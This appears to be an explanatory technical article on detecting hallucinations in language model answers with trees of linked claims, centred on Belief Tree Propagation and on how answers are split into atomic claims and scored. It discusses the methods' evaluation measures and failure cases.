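# Detecting hallucinations in language model answers with trees of linked claims

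## What a claim tree is and why one is built

A claim tree is a structure for judging whether a statement from a language model is true. That statement is the root, and the statements linked directly below it are its children. They can be separate facts it contains, reasons for or against it, or rival versions of it. A child can be the parent of further statements, and a statement with no children is a leaf. Each link has a logical relation, for example that the child must be true if the parent is. A program scores each statement and then combines the scores, working up from the leaves, to estimate whether the root is true.

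Such an estimate is useful because language models state falsehoods as fluently as truths. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare the models to students who guess on a hard exam when they are unsure. They argue that training and evaluation both reward guessing over admitting uncertainty, so "plausible yet incorrect statements", usually called hallucinations, persist even in state-of-the-art systems. The best-developed claim-tree method for detecting them is Belief Tree Propagation (BTProp), which Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM Hallucination Detection via Belief Tree Propagation*.

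### False, or unfaithful to a source

The word "hallucination" covers two faults. A factuality hallucination conflicts with the real world. A faithfulness hallucination departs from the user's instructions or from a text the user supplied. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example in which an article reports that the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, but a summary of the article says the agency rejected the vaccine. The summary is unfaithful because it contradicts the article, whether or not the article is true. If the article were wrong, a faithful summary would repeat the error.

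Surveys still use this split, including *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), but not everyone accepts it. The benchmark *HalluLens* (2025) separates hallucination from factuality, and its new tasks compare a model's output with its training data. On that view, a model that repeats a common error from its training data is factually wrong but not hallucinating. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) makes the same separation, on the grounds that judging factuality requires an outside authority, while judging hallucination requires only the evidence the model was supposed to use. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) try to combine the competing definitions. Under their definition, anyone who measures hallucination must state the "world" they measure it against and what to do when sources conflict.

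BTProp easily meets that condition. Hou and colleagues aim mainly at factual errors, so the reference is the real world. A hallucination is then a false statement that a model presents as true.

### Claims, scores and how to grade a detector

A claim is a statement that can be true or false. An atomic claim states one fact and makes sense without the surrounding text. The sentence "She moved to Paris in 1891 and studied physics there" is not atomic, because it states two facts and "she" is unclear on its own. Its first fact can be rewritten as the atomic claim "Marie Curie moved to Paris in 1891."

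A confidence score is a number from 0 to 1 for how likely a model takes a claim to be true. Hou and colleagues obtain it by prompting the model with "True or False?" and the claim, then comparing the probabilities that the next word is "True" or "False". If "True" has probability 0.72 and "False" has 0.08, the score is 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.08) = 0.9. Researchers in this field often call such a score, or a plain yes or no, the model's "belief", and mean nothing more by the word. *Language Models with Rationality* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2023) uses the working definition that a model believes a statement if it answers "yes" when asked whether the statement is true.

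Calibration is how closely a model's confidence scores match how often its claims are true. If a model gives a hundred claims a score of 0.9 and about ninety of them are true, it is well calibrated at that level. If only sixty are true, it is overconfident.

One statement entails another when the truth of the first guarantees the truth of the second. "Mammals give live birth" and "a giraffe is a mammal" together entail "giraffes give live birth". The first of these is not true of all mammals, since platypuses lay eggs, but entailment concerns only what would follow if it were true. Two statements contradict each other when they cannot both be true. Programs called natural language inference (NLI) models classify pairs of sentences as entailment, contradiction or neither.

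Tests of detectors often use two measures, and a small example shows how they differ. Suppose a detector gives each of five statements a suspicion score, with higher scores for statements more likely to be false. The two false statements get 0.9 and 0.4, and the three true ones get 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the share of false–true pairs in which the false statement has the higher score. The detector ranks five of the six pairs correctly, failing only where it scores a true statement at 0.6 and a false one at 0.4. Its AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores would give about 0.5.

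AUC-PR, the area under the precision–recall curve, tracks what share of the flagged statements are really false as the detector flags more of them. In the same list, the first statement flagged is false, so precision is 1. The second false statement is the third one flagged, so precision there is 2/3. The average of the two is 0.83, the same as the AUROC. If there were ten true statements at each of the three true scores instead of one, the AUROC would stay at 0.83. But the second false statement would come after ten true ones, so the precision on reaching it would drop to 2/12 and the AUC-PR would fall to 0.58. AUC-PR is therefore better than AUROC at revealing false alarms when false statements are rare.

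Neither measure tests calibration. A model that scored every true claim 0.99 and every false one 0.95 would get a perfect AUROC, but its scores would mislead anyone who read 0.95 as a 95% chance that the claim was true.

### The flat list

The simplest way to check a long answer is to check each of its facts separately, without a tree. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) did this in *FActScore*. They had language models write short biographies, broke each one into atomic facts, and checked each fact against Wikipedia. A biography's score is the share of its facts that Wikipedia supports. They checked facts instead of whole sentences because ChatGPT's sentences in 2023 contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of them mixed supported facts with unsupported ones. A single verdict on such a sentence would have been wrong about part of it.

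The procedure from that study is still in use, though the models are outdated. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes splitting an answer and checking the pieces against evidence as the common way to verify long answers. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the method, restates the original assumptions that nobody can dispute whether the source supports a given fact, that every fact matters equally, and that the pieces of information in the source don't conflict or overlap.

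A flat list cannot use the logical relations between claims. There is a sign of this problem in the original data, where human annotators marked 14% of the facts from InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, as irrelevant. Most of these depended on an earlier fact in the same biography that had turned out to be unsupported. For example, if a biography wrongly calls a man a novelist, a later remark about the style of his novels is neither right nor wrong, because there are no novels to describe. A list of separate verdicts doesn't show that the second claim depends on the first.

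A flat list also contains only the claims made in the answer. This matters little if they can be checked against a good encyclopedia. But if only the model itself is available to check them, each claim gets a single unsupported judgment, with nothing to compare it to.

### Water on Mount Everest

Hou and colleagues introduce their method with an example, a false statement about the freezing point of water. The table lists the six claims in their tree, in paraphrase.

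| No. | Claim | How it enters the tree | Relation to parent | In fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | On top of Mount Everest, where air pressure is much lower than at sea level, water's freezing point is as low as −40°C | Root | None | False |
| 1 | Air pressure on the summit is lower than at sea level | Split from claim 0 | Equivalent to claim 0 when joined with claim 2 | True |
| 2 | On the summit, water's freezing point can be as low as −40°C | Split from claim 0 | Equivalent to claim 0 when joined with claim 1 | False |
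| 3 | Lower pressure can bring down water's boiling point but not its freezing point | Premise against claim 2 | Contradicts claim 2 | True |
| 4 | Low pressure does not change the chemical properties that set the freezing point | Premise against claim 2 | Contradicts claim 2 | True |
| 5 | On the summit, water's freezing point can be as low as −2°C | Correction of claim 2 | Contradicts claim 2 | False |

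The top layer splits the root into claims 1 and 2, as the flat list does. The root is true exactly when both are true. The second layer adds claims 3, 4 and 5, which a flat list would not include because they were not in the original answer. The model generated them when asked for reasons bearing on claim 2 and when asked where the freezing point lies.

The model's confidence in each of the six claims was 0.9 or higher, so a flat list scored by that confidence would have passed the statement. In the tree, the same scores are a warning, because claims 2 and 3 cannot both be true. The core idea of the approach is that when a model is confident in two statements that contradict each other, at least one of the two scores is wrong.

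The clash alone is not enough to tell which one. In this tree, three claims count against claim 2 and nothing beneath it counts in its favor, so it makes sense to lower confidence in claim 2. Confidence in the root falls too, because the root needs both of its parts. A false child can still cast doubt on its parent, as claim 5 does. The model gave −2°C when prompted for a temperature, and if the freezing point can go no lower than that, −40°C is wrong.

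The three-to-one tally is weaker evidence than it looks, because claims 3 and 4 make nearly the same point and the same model wrote both. Hou and colleagues say their method assumes that errors in the confidence scores are "sporadic". Scattered errors tend to contradict correct claims elsewhere in the tree. But if a misconception affected everything a model wrote on a subject, the child claims would agree with the false root, and nothing in the tree would contradict it.

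Trees can also help identify a true statement that has a low score. In another example, Hou and colleagues imagine a model that gives a confidence of only 0.1 to the root statement that a star's temperature depends on its mass and energy. One child, that less massive stars are cooler, follows from the root and scores 0.9. A second child, that outside factors such as a surrounding nebula set the temperature, contradicts the root and scores 0.1. They call this pattern logically inconsistent, which is a little too strong. The pattern is unlikely, but logic does not rule it out, because a false statement can have true consequences and two rival statements can both be false. In the Everest example, a true contradicting claim would refute its parent outright, whereas here the children only change how likely the root is to be true. A method that handles both cases has to work with probabilities,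 which most of BTProp's predecessors did not do.

### From entailment trees to BTProp

The tree form comes from work on explaining answers already known to be correct. For *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees*, Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues (2021) asked trained annotators to write out how the correct answers to grade-school science questions follow from simpler facts. One step combines "a mirror is a kind of reflective object" with the rule that light bounces off reflective objects to conclude that light bounces off mirrors. The collection, EntailmentBank, holds 1,840 trees with an average of 7.6 statements each, and took about 600 hours of paid work. Its standard of entailment is looser than a logician's, because a conclusion counts if "a person would typically infer" it. The trees contain no confidence scores or contradictions, which the annotators did not need because they already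 knew the answers were correct.

Jung, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Maieutic Prompting*, used the tree to find the answer. They had noticed that GPT-3 would accept both "One is a number that comes before zero" and "One is a number that comes after zero", so a single answer from it was weak evidence. They prompted it to explain why a statement was true and also why it was false, and then did the same for each explanation. For the question whether Captain Kirk is part of *Star Wars*, the "false" branch produced the explanation that Kirk is a character in *Star Trek*. A branch ended when the model accepted an explanation and rejected its negation, or the reverse.

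Each explanation then added constraints, with one weight for the model's confidence in the explanation and another for how well it fitted the answer it was meant to explain. A solver chose the true and false labels that satisfied constraints with the greatest total weight, which is known as a weighted MAX-SAT problem. In the main experiments, Jung and colleagues replaced the second kind of weight with relations from an NLI model, which could also compare claims on different branches. On the development questions of CREAK, a set of true-or-false statements that call for common sense and factual knowledge, accuracy was 85.2%, against 60.3% when GPT-3 answered directly. CREAK tests question answering, so this result does not show how well the method finds errors in a model's own prose.

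Kassner and colleagues extended the tree to a graph in a system named REFLEX. When asked separately whether giraffes and spiders give live birth, their model answered yes to both, with higher confidence for spiders. It also accepted the statement that spiders do not give live birth. REFLEX links each statement to its negation, which exposed the conflict, and a solver changed the label on the claim that spiders give live birth to false. The graphs averaged more than 350 statements per question. As a safeguard that maieutic prompting lacked, Kassner and colleagues asked the model whether it accepted each inference from one statement to another, as well as each statement.

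Across three question-answering datasets, REFLEX raised the consistency of the model's beliefs by 8 to 11 percentage points "without harming overall answer accuracy". The claim about accuracy is only that it did not suffer, and a set of beliefs can be perfectly consistent and still be false.

Hou and colleagues object that this line of work treats the model's beliefs as calibrated when they generally are not. This objection is somewhat broad, since Kassner and colleagues did rescale their model's raw scores, which clustered near 0 and 1. BTProp instead separates the truth of each claim, which nobody can observe directly, from the model's confidence score, which it treats as a noisy observation of that truth. The noise can be measured on statements whose truth is already known. In one set of biographical sentences, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 gave a confidence of 0.9 or more to 65% of the true sentences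 and 32% of the false ones, so a high score is some evidence for a claim but far from proof. BTProp accounts for this noise when it combines the scores in the tree, and it returns a probability that the root is true, where the earlier solvers returned a single best set of labels. Hou and colleagues report gains of 3% to 9% over the best earlier detectors, measured by AUROC and AUC-PR.

### Where the scores come from

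In all the systems from maieutic prompting to BTProp, a language model produces the scores. Nobody has to assemble a database, and the method can run on subjects that no convenient reference work covers. The drawback is that the model scores its own claims.

Other tree-based systems take their scores from documents. *HalluTree* (Oomen, Orshansky and colleagues, 2025) breaks a summary into sub-claims to verify it against the text it summarizes. This tests faithfulness, so a summary that accurately repeats an error in its source should pass. *ToE* (2026) verifies claims with evidence retrieved from several sources, a task related to hallucination detection. If a claim's score looks unreliable, a language model splits the claim into two to four weighted sub-claims, each about a different matter, such as a person's identity or the size of a quantity, and the system passes the new scores back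 up the tree. *FactReasoner* (2025) also uses retrieved texts, but it links an answer's atomic claims to passages that entail or contradict them and does not build a tree of further claims beneath each one.

Document scores can catch an error that a model repeats consistently, which a tree based only on the model's own judgments will miss. But a document may not mention the point being checked. Min and colleagues encountered this problem even with human checkers. One of their annotators marked as unsupported the claim that Zamfir Arbore had been on the staff of *Românul*. Wikipedia's page on Arbore did not mention it, but the page on *Românul* did.

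## Splitting an answer into atomic claims

A claim tree checks one statement, but a language model's answer may contain dozens. Before building any trees, a program has to split the answer into sentences, replace pronouns and other references with names, drop sentences that assert nothing checkable, split the rest into claims, and decide when a claim is small enough to stop splitting. In BTProp, each sentence that remains after the first three steps becomes the root of its own tree, and the claims split from it become the first layer of children. Errors at this stage are hard to undo. If a claim differs in meaning from its original sentence, even an accurate score for the claim doesn't show whether the answer is correct.

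### One sentence through the steps

Hou and colleagues use the second sentence of a model-written biography of John Russell Reynolds as an example. A model following their prompts would apply the steps to it roughly as follows (the wording is slightly altered).

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Cut | He was born in London, the son of a barrister, and attended Eton College and Trinity College, Cambridge |
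| Resolve references | John Russell Reynolds was born in London, the son of a barrister, and attended Eton College and Trinity College, Cambridge |
| Look for checkable content | Keep the sentence, since records could confirm or refute every part |
| Split | (1) John Russell Reynolds was born in London. (2) John Russell Reynolds was the son of a barrister. (3) John Russell Reynolds attended Eton College. (4) John Russell Reynolds attended Trinity College, Cambridge |
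| Stop | Leave all four claims alone, since each asserts one fact |

Splitting text into sentences is the easy part. Hou and colleagues used test sets that were already divided into sentences or short segments, and for raw text an ordinary sentence splitter is mostly enough. In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) describe Claimify, a system that uses a standard splitter and joins any fragment under five characters to the sentence after it, so that a stray "1." from a numbered list doesn't count as a sentence.

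To resolve references, Hou and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the target sentence along with the whole paragraph. They asked it to replace pronouns and partial names with full names, without changing the meaning or adding information.

The next step removes sentences like "Sure!", which appears in one of the test sets with the label "true". Leaving it in would give a detector credit for approving a sentence that asserts nothing. Hou and colleagues removed such sentences by hand, which is practical for a small benchmark but not for a system in daily use. Their splitting prompt also includes an automatic filter. If a sentence is pure opinion, such as that pizza is the best food ever, the model should reply that it contains no check-worthy claims. The version of the prompt for Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, also excludes hypotheticals, with the example "Let's assume there is a highest prime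 number". This exclusion matters because a mathematician usually makes that assumption to refute it.

Whether a sentence contains a factual claim is partly a matter of opinion. Metropolitansky and Larson had three annotators judge this for 6,490 sentences from answers by Microsoft's Copilot chatbot. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, the annotators scored 0.44 in their first practice round and 0.72 after discussing their disagreements.

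Hou and colleagues ask for the split to include every distinct factual claim. Each claim must be verifiable, use full names and not overlap with the others. BTProp splits the root once and assumes that the resulting claims are atomic. If the split produces only one claim, BTProp treats the sentence as already atomic and generates children in other ways.

Claimify, unlike BTProp, has a procedure for sentences with two possible readings. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example that AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B, which could mean that both companies did both things or that each did one. Claimify uses a language model to judge whether a group of readers would probably agree on one reading, given the question and the surrounding text. If not, Claimify drops the whole sentence, including any parts that are clear. This avoids checking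 a claim the answer never made, but it also leaves any false statement in the dropped sentence unchecked.

### What goes wrong

Even the examples in BTProp's prompt have faults. In one, a sentence says that China has overtaken the United States in GDP measured by purchasing power parity (PPP), which adjusts for price differences between countries, and that India should overtake China by 2030. The first claim in the example split keeps the PPP qualifier, but the second says only that India is projected to overtake China "in terms of GDP by 2030". That is a different forecast, which could be false at market exchange rates even if the original is true. Language models imitate the examples in a prompt, so they may well repeat this fault in their own splits.

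A lost negation is worse than a lost qualifier because it reverses the meaning. "Neither Mercury nor Venus has a moon" splits correctly into "Mercury has no moon" and "Venus has no moon". A split that applies the negation only to Mercury produces the false claim "Venus has a moon".

Some sentences should not be split at all. "The treaty dates from 1850 or 1851" does not assert either date, so if a program splits it into two claims, at least one must be false, even when the sentence is true. Conditionals cause a similar problem, since "if the dam fails, the town will flood" does not assert that the dam will fail. *CLATTER* (Eliav, Cattan and colleagues, 2025) starts from the view that a sentence is a conjunction of smaller facts, which holds when "and" joins its parts but not in these cases.

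Splitting an answer can also add facts that the answer doesn't state. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (Lu, Ziems and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways of splitting a passage about the tennis player Gabriela Sabatini. According to the passage, she pursued other interests after retiring in 1996 and "also established" a foundation. One method's output includes the claim that she established it after her retirement. The passage doesn't state this, though it is a natural guess. Claimify puts inferred material in square brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]", so that readers can see what the answer left implicit.

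A decomposer may also correct an error while rewriting the sentence that contains it. The hallucination detector then misses the error, because the false statement was removed before it could be checked. *MedSNIP* (2026), which covers fact verification for medical text, therefore includes an instruction to preserve the answer's stance and "NOT correct claims that look wrong".

The Sabatini passage also shows overlap. The splitting prompt from Min and colleagues' FActScore study produced one claim that her foundation supports children's education, another that it supports sports programs, and a third that it supports both in Argentina. The first two omit the location, and the third repeats them. BTProp's prompt produces a subtler overlap when it splits a sentence about deserts into "The world's largest desert is Antarctica" and "Antarctica is larger than the Sahara". Since the Sahara is a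 desert, the first claim entails the second. If Antarctica were smaller than the Sahara, both claims would be false, and a simple count would record one mistake as two.

An omission causes the opposite problem. If the decomposer leaves out the only false part of a sentence, every remaining claim can pass verification. Eliav and colleagues note that omissions are especially likely to mislead when the missing part contradicts the source.

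Fragments can also be too small to preserve the original meaning. Lu and colleagues used a prompt to generate a set of over-split claims. One example in the prompt splits "Bateman has directed two short films" into "Bateman had directed films", "There are two films" and "Films are short". Read on its own, the last fragment is false of most films, so a system that requires every fragment to be true would reject a correct sentence.

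### How small a claim should be

Splitting has no clear stopping point. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban", which obviously contains two claims, one for each state. But one can also extract "At least one state has implemented a plastic bag ban" and even "California exists". They leave atomicity out of their criteria for a good decomposition for this reason, and because earlier studies found that finer claims did not reliably improve fact-checking.

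BTProp's prompt splits answers less finely than its own instructions might suggest. It treats "The software 'Photoshop' was released by Adobe Systems in 1988" as a single claim. Adobe did release Photoshop, but in 1990, so one verdict covers both a correct publisher and a wrong year. Splitting the sentence into one claim about the publisher and another about the year would isolate the error.

Each further split also removes context. From a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles, Metropolitansky and Larson extract the claim "John Smith supports government regulations". The claim is grammatical and has no pronouns, but it doesn't specify which regulations. If a search found Smith opposing regulation of health care, a verifier would reject the claim, although nothing had contradicted the original sentence. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) describes this as a conflict between isolating facts and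 restoring their context. Its solution is to keep the pieces short and score the evidence again against the full claim.

Another solution is to keep the context attached to the claim. *TriQua* (2026) represents a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, and attaches any qualifiers to this triple instead of making them separate claims. In the India example, the PPP measure and the year 2030 would both be qualifiers of one forecast.

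The right size for a claim may depend on the kind of text. *MedSNIP* has separate rules for consumer health answers and for clinical vignettes, which are short patient cases. In a consumer answer, a sentence that lists drowsiness, dizziness and confusion as side effects becomes three claims, because a drug could cause two of them and not the third. A sentence in a vignette normally stays whole, even if it contains a causal chain, because a diagnosis often depends on how findings combine and separate claims would lose those connections.

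### Matching claim size to the verifier

Lu and colleagues asked whether the best claim size depends on the program that will judge the claims. They measure size as the base-2 logarithm of the number of facts, so a claim with one fact has size 0 and a claim with four has size 2. They started with single facts that people had extracted from biographies written by ChatGPT and the search assistant Perplexity, then repeatedly merged claims in pairs, up to size 4 (16 facts). They also split the single facts into the partly trivial fragments described above.

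They then gave the claims to several verifiers, each consisting of a language model and a way of prompting it. For each claim they recorded the verifier's confidence, defined as the gap between the probabilities it assigned to "True" and "False". Confidence peaked at different claim sizes for different verifiers. Llama 3 8B, when given retrieved passages, was most confident on claims that held a single fact, while a small model trained specifically on this task was most confident on claims that held four.

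To exploit these differences, Lu and colleagues trained DyDecomp, a small decision model with 4.73 million parameters. It takes one claim at a time and chooses whether to split it in two or leave it whole. A separate language model does the splitting, and the process ends when DyDecomp chooses to leave every remaining claim whole. Training rewards a split by how much it raises the verifier's confidence, whether or not the verifier is correct. Suppose the verifier assigns the original claim a probability of 0.7 for "True" and 0.3 for "False". Its confidence is the difference, 0.4. If its confidence is 0.8 for one half and 0.6 for the other, the average is 0.7 and the reward is 0.3.

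Lu and colleagues used confidence in place of accuracy because newly created claims have no labels, and the two correlated strongly across their conditions (0.88, where 1 is perfect). With this substitute, DyDecomp raised accuracy on the Perplexity biographies by an average of 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with four fixed splitting methods, for claims with two or four facts.

DyDecomp mostly failed on the ChatGPT biographies. Lu and colleagues describe the improvement in accuracy there as negligible, but their results generally show a loss. In five of the six settings with two or four facts per claim, DyDecomp was the least accurate of the five methods. Its worst case, in which Llama 3 8B judged four-fact claims with no documents to consult, is also the one most like BTProp's situation. DyDecomp's confidence there was slightly higher than that of the FActScore prompt, 0.583 against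 0.553, but its accuracy was 0.509 against 0.809. Lu and colleagues attribute the contrast between the two datasets to the ChatGPT claims being harder to verify. A weak verifier can become more confident without becoming more accurate, and training on confidence alone rewards the higher confidence either way.

### Training the decomposer on labels and quality

DyDecomp only decides when to split, while *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (DAD) trains the model that writes the claims. The model is a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. In one response, it finds the checkable part of a sentence, rewrites it to stand alone, lists relations such as cause, time, comparison or negation, and then writes the claims. Listing the relations is meant to keep the split from losing them. For context, the model also sees the question and two sentences on each side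 of the sentence it is splitting.

DAD first learned from about 13,700 examples written by a much larger Llama model with 405 billion parameters. It was then trained with reinforcement learning on about 2,300 labeled passages from Lu and colleagues' data, using a reward with three equally weighted parts. The first part rewards correct formatting. The second measures how well a verifier's judgment of the claims matches the passage's known label. For the third, another language model checks whether each claim is verifiable, relevant to the question, complete in its qualifiers, explicit about names, and free of added information.

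The second part fixes the main weakness in DyDecomp's reward. If the verifier gives two claims probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, their geometric mean is √(0.9 × 0.8), or about 0.85. If the passage is true, the reward is 1 − (0.85 − 1)², about 0.98. If it's false, the reward is 1 − 0.85², about 0.28. The decomposer now loses most of this part of its reward when the verifier is confident and wrong.

The evaluation covered six settings in which a verifier compared claims with retrieved evidence. None used a claim tree. The table gives the average number of claims per input and the macro-F1. F1 combines precision and recall, and macro-F1 averages it over supported and unsupported statements so that both count equally. VeriScore is an earlier prompt that focuses on verifiable claims.

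| Decomposer | Average claims | Macro-F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DyDecomp | 1.66 | 65.91 |
| FActScore prompt, 8B model | 22.92 | 65.51 |
| VeriScore prompt, 8B model | 8.33 | 69.76 |
| DAD prompt, 8B model without training | 7.75 | 69.17 |
| DAD prompt, 405B model without training | 8.71 | 71.07 |
| DAD, trained 8B model | 8.14 | 71.75 |

The very coarse and very fine decompositions both did badly, although the systems differ in more than claim size. The small advantage over VeriScore calls for some caution, because part of the FActScore and VeriScore data comes from an earlier study with a similar setup. Training did not always help. On FELM, the full system scored 67.23%, slightly below the same prompt without training.

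For hallucination detection, DyDecomp's results on long Copilot answers are more worrying than its average. It passed 93.69% of the supported answers but caught only 8.02% of the unsupported ones. An unsupported answer usually mixes true and false statements, and when one claim covers half the answer, a search is unlikely to find evidence against the false part. DAD caught 50% of the unsupported answers but passed only 61.06% of the supported ones.

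Another experiment suggests why the checklist was necessary. When the developers skipped the initial examples and rewarded only formatting and agreement with the verifier, the model wrote fewer claims. On FELM, the average number of claims fell from 5.05 to 3.40, and macro-F1 fell from 68.57% to 64.94%. On Perplexity biographies, which resemble the training data, the same change improved macro-F1. A decomposer that has adapted to one verifier and one kind of text may therefore need retraining when either changes.

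Oomen and colleagues avoid atomic claims in HalluTree. They ask GPT-4o to keep sub-claims close in structure to whole sentences or complete clauses, to preserve meaning and prevent over-splitting. This protects qualifiers and negations, but an error is harder to locate in a clause with several facts. Their experiments do not compare clauses with atomic claims in the same system, so the choice is plausible but untested.

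For a tree like BTProp's, the evidence favors moderate splitting. If a claim is slightly too large, the premises and corrections below it can still expose a wrong detail, whereas the children of a meaningless fragment inherit its misreading. Lu and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B, one of the models Hou and colleagues used, was most confident about four-fact claims when it had no documents. This gives only some support for larger claims, because the ChatGPT results show that confidence can differ greatly from accuracy.

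### Writing the claim and its search query together

Systems that check claims against the web often use the claim itself as the search query. But a claim must include all of its names, dates and qualifiers to be judged fairly, while a good query is short and doesn't assume the answer. For the Photoshop claim, "Photoshop first release date" is a better query than the full sentence, which includes the wrong year.

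Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *JointCQ*, trained a model to write both claims and the search queries for checking them in one pass. They collected questions, had four language models answer them, and used a larger model to draft claims and queries. A filter then removed bad examples. Claims had to follow from the question and answer, capture all the checkable information, and make sense alone. Queries had to be relevant, concise and usable in a search engine. They fine-tuned a model with 14 billion parameters on the filtered examples, half of them in English and half in Chinese.

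Only 61.8% of the drafted claims made sense alone at the first attempt, while every other criterion had a pass rate above 90%. The missing context is often in the question. For example, "It opened in 1937" may be a good answer, but as a separate claim it doesn't show what opened. Xu and colleagues therefore treat the question as part of the source text, as Claimify and DAD also do.

In a sentence-level test of hallucination detection in question answering, searching with the claims instead of the queries lowered the system's F1 by 4.82 percentage points. Training on unfiltered examples also lowered performance, as did having a general model write the claims and queries in separate steps. The queries are useful only in a tree that consults documents rather than relying on a model's own judgment. There, they let each claim stay long enough to be accurate.

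### Checks before scoring

Simple automatic checks can catch several faults. *CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) compares the names, dates, numbers and amounts in a sentence with those in its claims. For the Reynolds sentence, London, Eton College and Trinity College, Cambridge must all appear somewhere in the list of claims. However, checking the list as a whole can miss a detail left out of one claim. In the India example, PPP is missing from the second claim, but the list would still pass because the first claim mentions it. Words such as "not", "only" and "projected" need a separate check because they are neither names nor numbers.

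Tran and colleagues also look for pronouns that still need a name and for claims that contain more than one assertion. To find the latter, they use a grammatical parser to check for two clauses, each with its own subject and verb, and they ignore simple pairs like "Paris and Berlin". In a sample of 200 claims, the parser raised false alarms on 4%, compared with 19% for a search for words such as "and" and "because". Because the parser check ignores such pairs, it would not flag a claim that Reynolds attended both Eton and Trinity.

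To find duplicates, they convert each claim into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and flag pairs with a similarity of at least 0.92, where 1 means identical. Flagged pairs are worth reading before deleting either claim, because two distinct facts in similar wording can also score high. The Antarctica claims need another test, which checks whether one claim in the list entails another.

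A more thorough check compares meaning in both directions. Eliav and colleagues define soundness as the share of claims that follow from the original sentence, and completeness as whether the claims together cover everything in it (1 if they do, 0 if they don't). If a decomposer added the claim that Reynolds himself became a barrister to the four correct ones, soundness would be 4/5 and completeness would still be 1. If it left out Eton instead, soundness would be 1 and completeness 0.

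A language model seems better than a standard NLI model at checking whether a claim follows from its source. Metropolitansky and Larson labeled 80 claims by hand for this. GPT-4o with a suitable prompt disagreed with their labels on five claims, while the NLI model disagreed on 12 in its better configuration and 32 in the other.

Missing context is harder to see by reading a claim, as the John Smith example shows. Metropolitansky and Larson propose writing a second version of the claim with as much context as possible, searching for evidence on both, and comparing the verdicts. If the verdicts differ, the first version left out context that matters. The method doubles the searching, so it makes more sense on a sample than on every claim.

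When a check fails, Tran and colleagues first apply fixed rules, such as inserting a missing name or splitting a claim between clauses. If problems remain, they let the language model try once to repair them. They allow only one attempt because the model can create a new compound claim while fixing another, so repeated repairs may not converge.

Finally, it's worth reading some decompositions by hand. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two authors read 410 claims from 15 answers. Only one claim misstated its source, and three claims were missing from the decompositions, but 13 did not make sense alone. *VetScore* (2026), a fact-checking study of veterinary answers, reports faults in 11 of 120 text segments, five of which involved slight changes of meaning. The study then corrected the faulty decompositions and reran the rest of the pipeline.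 The scores of the affected segments changed by 0.07 on average, or 0.006 across all 120. That is reassuring for this pipeline, but one bad claim could have a larger effect in a tree that rejects its root whenever a single child is false, so the rerun is worth repeating on the tree.

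## Generating premises and corrections

Splitting a sentence can isolate a false claim without making the model much less sure of it. Hou and colleagues give an example from a model-written biography of the Nigerian historian Adiele Afigbo. One sentence gives his dates as 1941–2006, but he lived from 1937 to 2009. GPT-3.5 gave the whole sentence a confidence of 1.00. After the split, it gave 1.00 to each of the claims that Afigbo was a historian and that he was a professor at the University of Nigeria, and 0.97 to the claim that he lived from 1941 to 2006. BTProp splits only once, so it has to test the false claim in another way.

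Other claims cannot be split into smaller facts at all. One example, from *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024), is that it is a good idea to drink milk when you have a cough. There are still reasons for this claim (milk is a traditional remedy) and against it (no scientific studies confirm that it works).

BTProp therefore has two more ways to generate children. It can prompt the model for premises, which are reasons that bear on the claim, or for corrections, which are versions of the claim rewritten to match the model's own answer to a question. Both add statements that were not in the original text, so there is something to compare the claim with.

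### Premises

BTProp gets premises by prompting the model to judge whether the claim is true and to explain its judgment. If the model accepts the claim, its explanations become supportive premises. BTProp asks for contradictory premises only if the model rejects the claim. Each premise then gets a confidence score, and BTProp discards any premise that is logically unrelated to the claim.

One of the published trees starts from a false statement about water at high elevations. The table gives its claims in paraphrase.

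| No. | Claim | How it enters the tree | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | High up, where air pressure is lower, water can freeze slightly below 0°C | Root | 0.99 |
| 1 | High up, water can freeze slightly below 0°C | Split from claim 0 | 0.99 |
| 2 | Lower air pressure plays a part in water freezing at lower temperatures | Split from claim 0 | 0.10 |
| 3 | Water needs the same temperature to freeze at every elevation | Premise against claim 1 | 0.97 |
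| 4 | Experiments consistently find that water freezes at 0°C in normal conditions | Premise against claim 1 | 0.99 |
| 5 | Raising the pressure lowers the freezing point, and reducing it does not | Premise against claim 2 | 0.19 |
| 6 | It is a misconception that lower pressure makes water freeze at lower temperatures | Premise against claim 2 | 0.06 |

BTProp correctly ends with a low probability for the root. The model had already given claim 2 a low score, and claims 3 and 4 count against claim 1. But the tree contains errors. Claim 4 does not really contradict claim 1, since a mountaintop is not "normal conditions". Claims 5 and 6 are both correct (thin air raises the freezing point of water by a few thousandths of a degree), yet the model that wrote them gave them scores of 0.19 and 0.06. Because these claims count against claim 2, their low scores made claim 2 look more likely and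 pulled the tree toward the wrong answer.

### Premises and the model's first opinion

This procedure may reinforce a model's errors. If the model wrongly accepts a claim, it writes only reasons in favor of the claim and will probably accept those too, so the error has more support in the tree than it had as a single claim.

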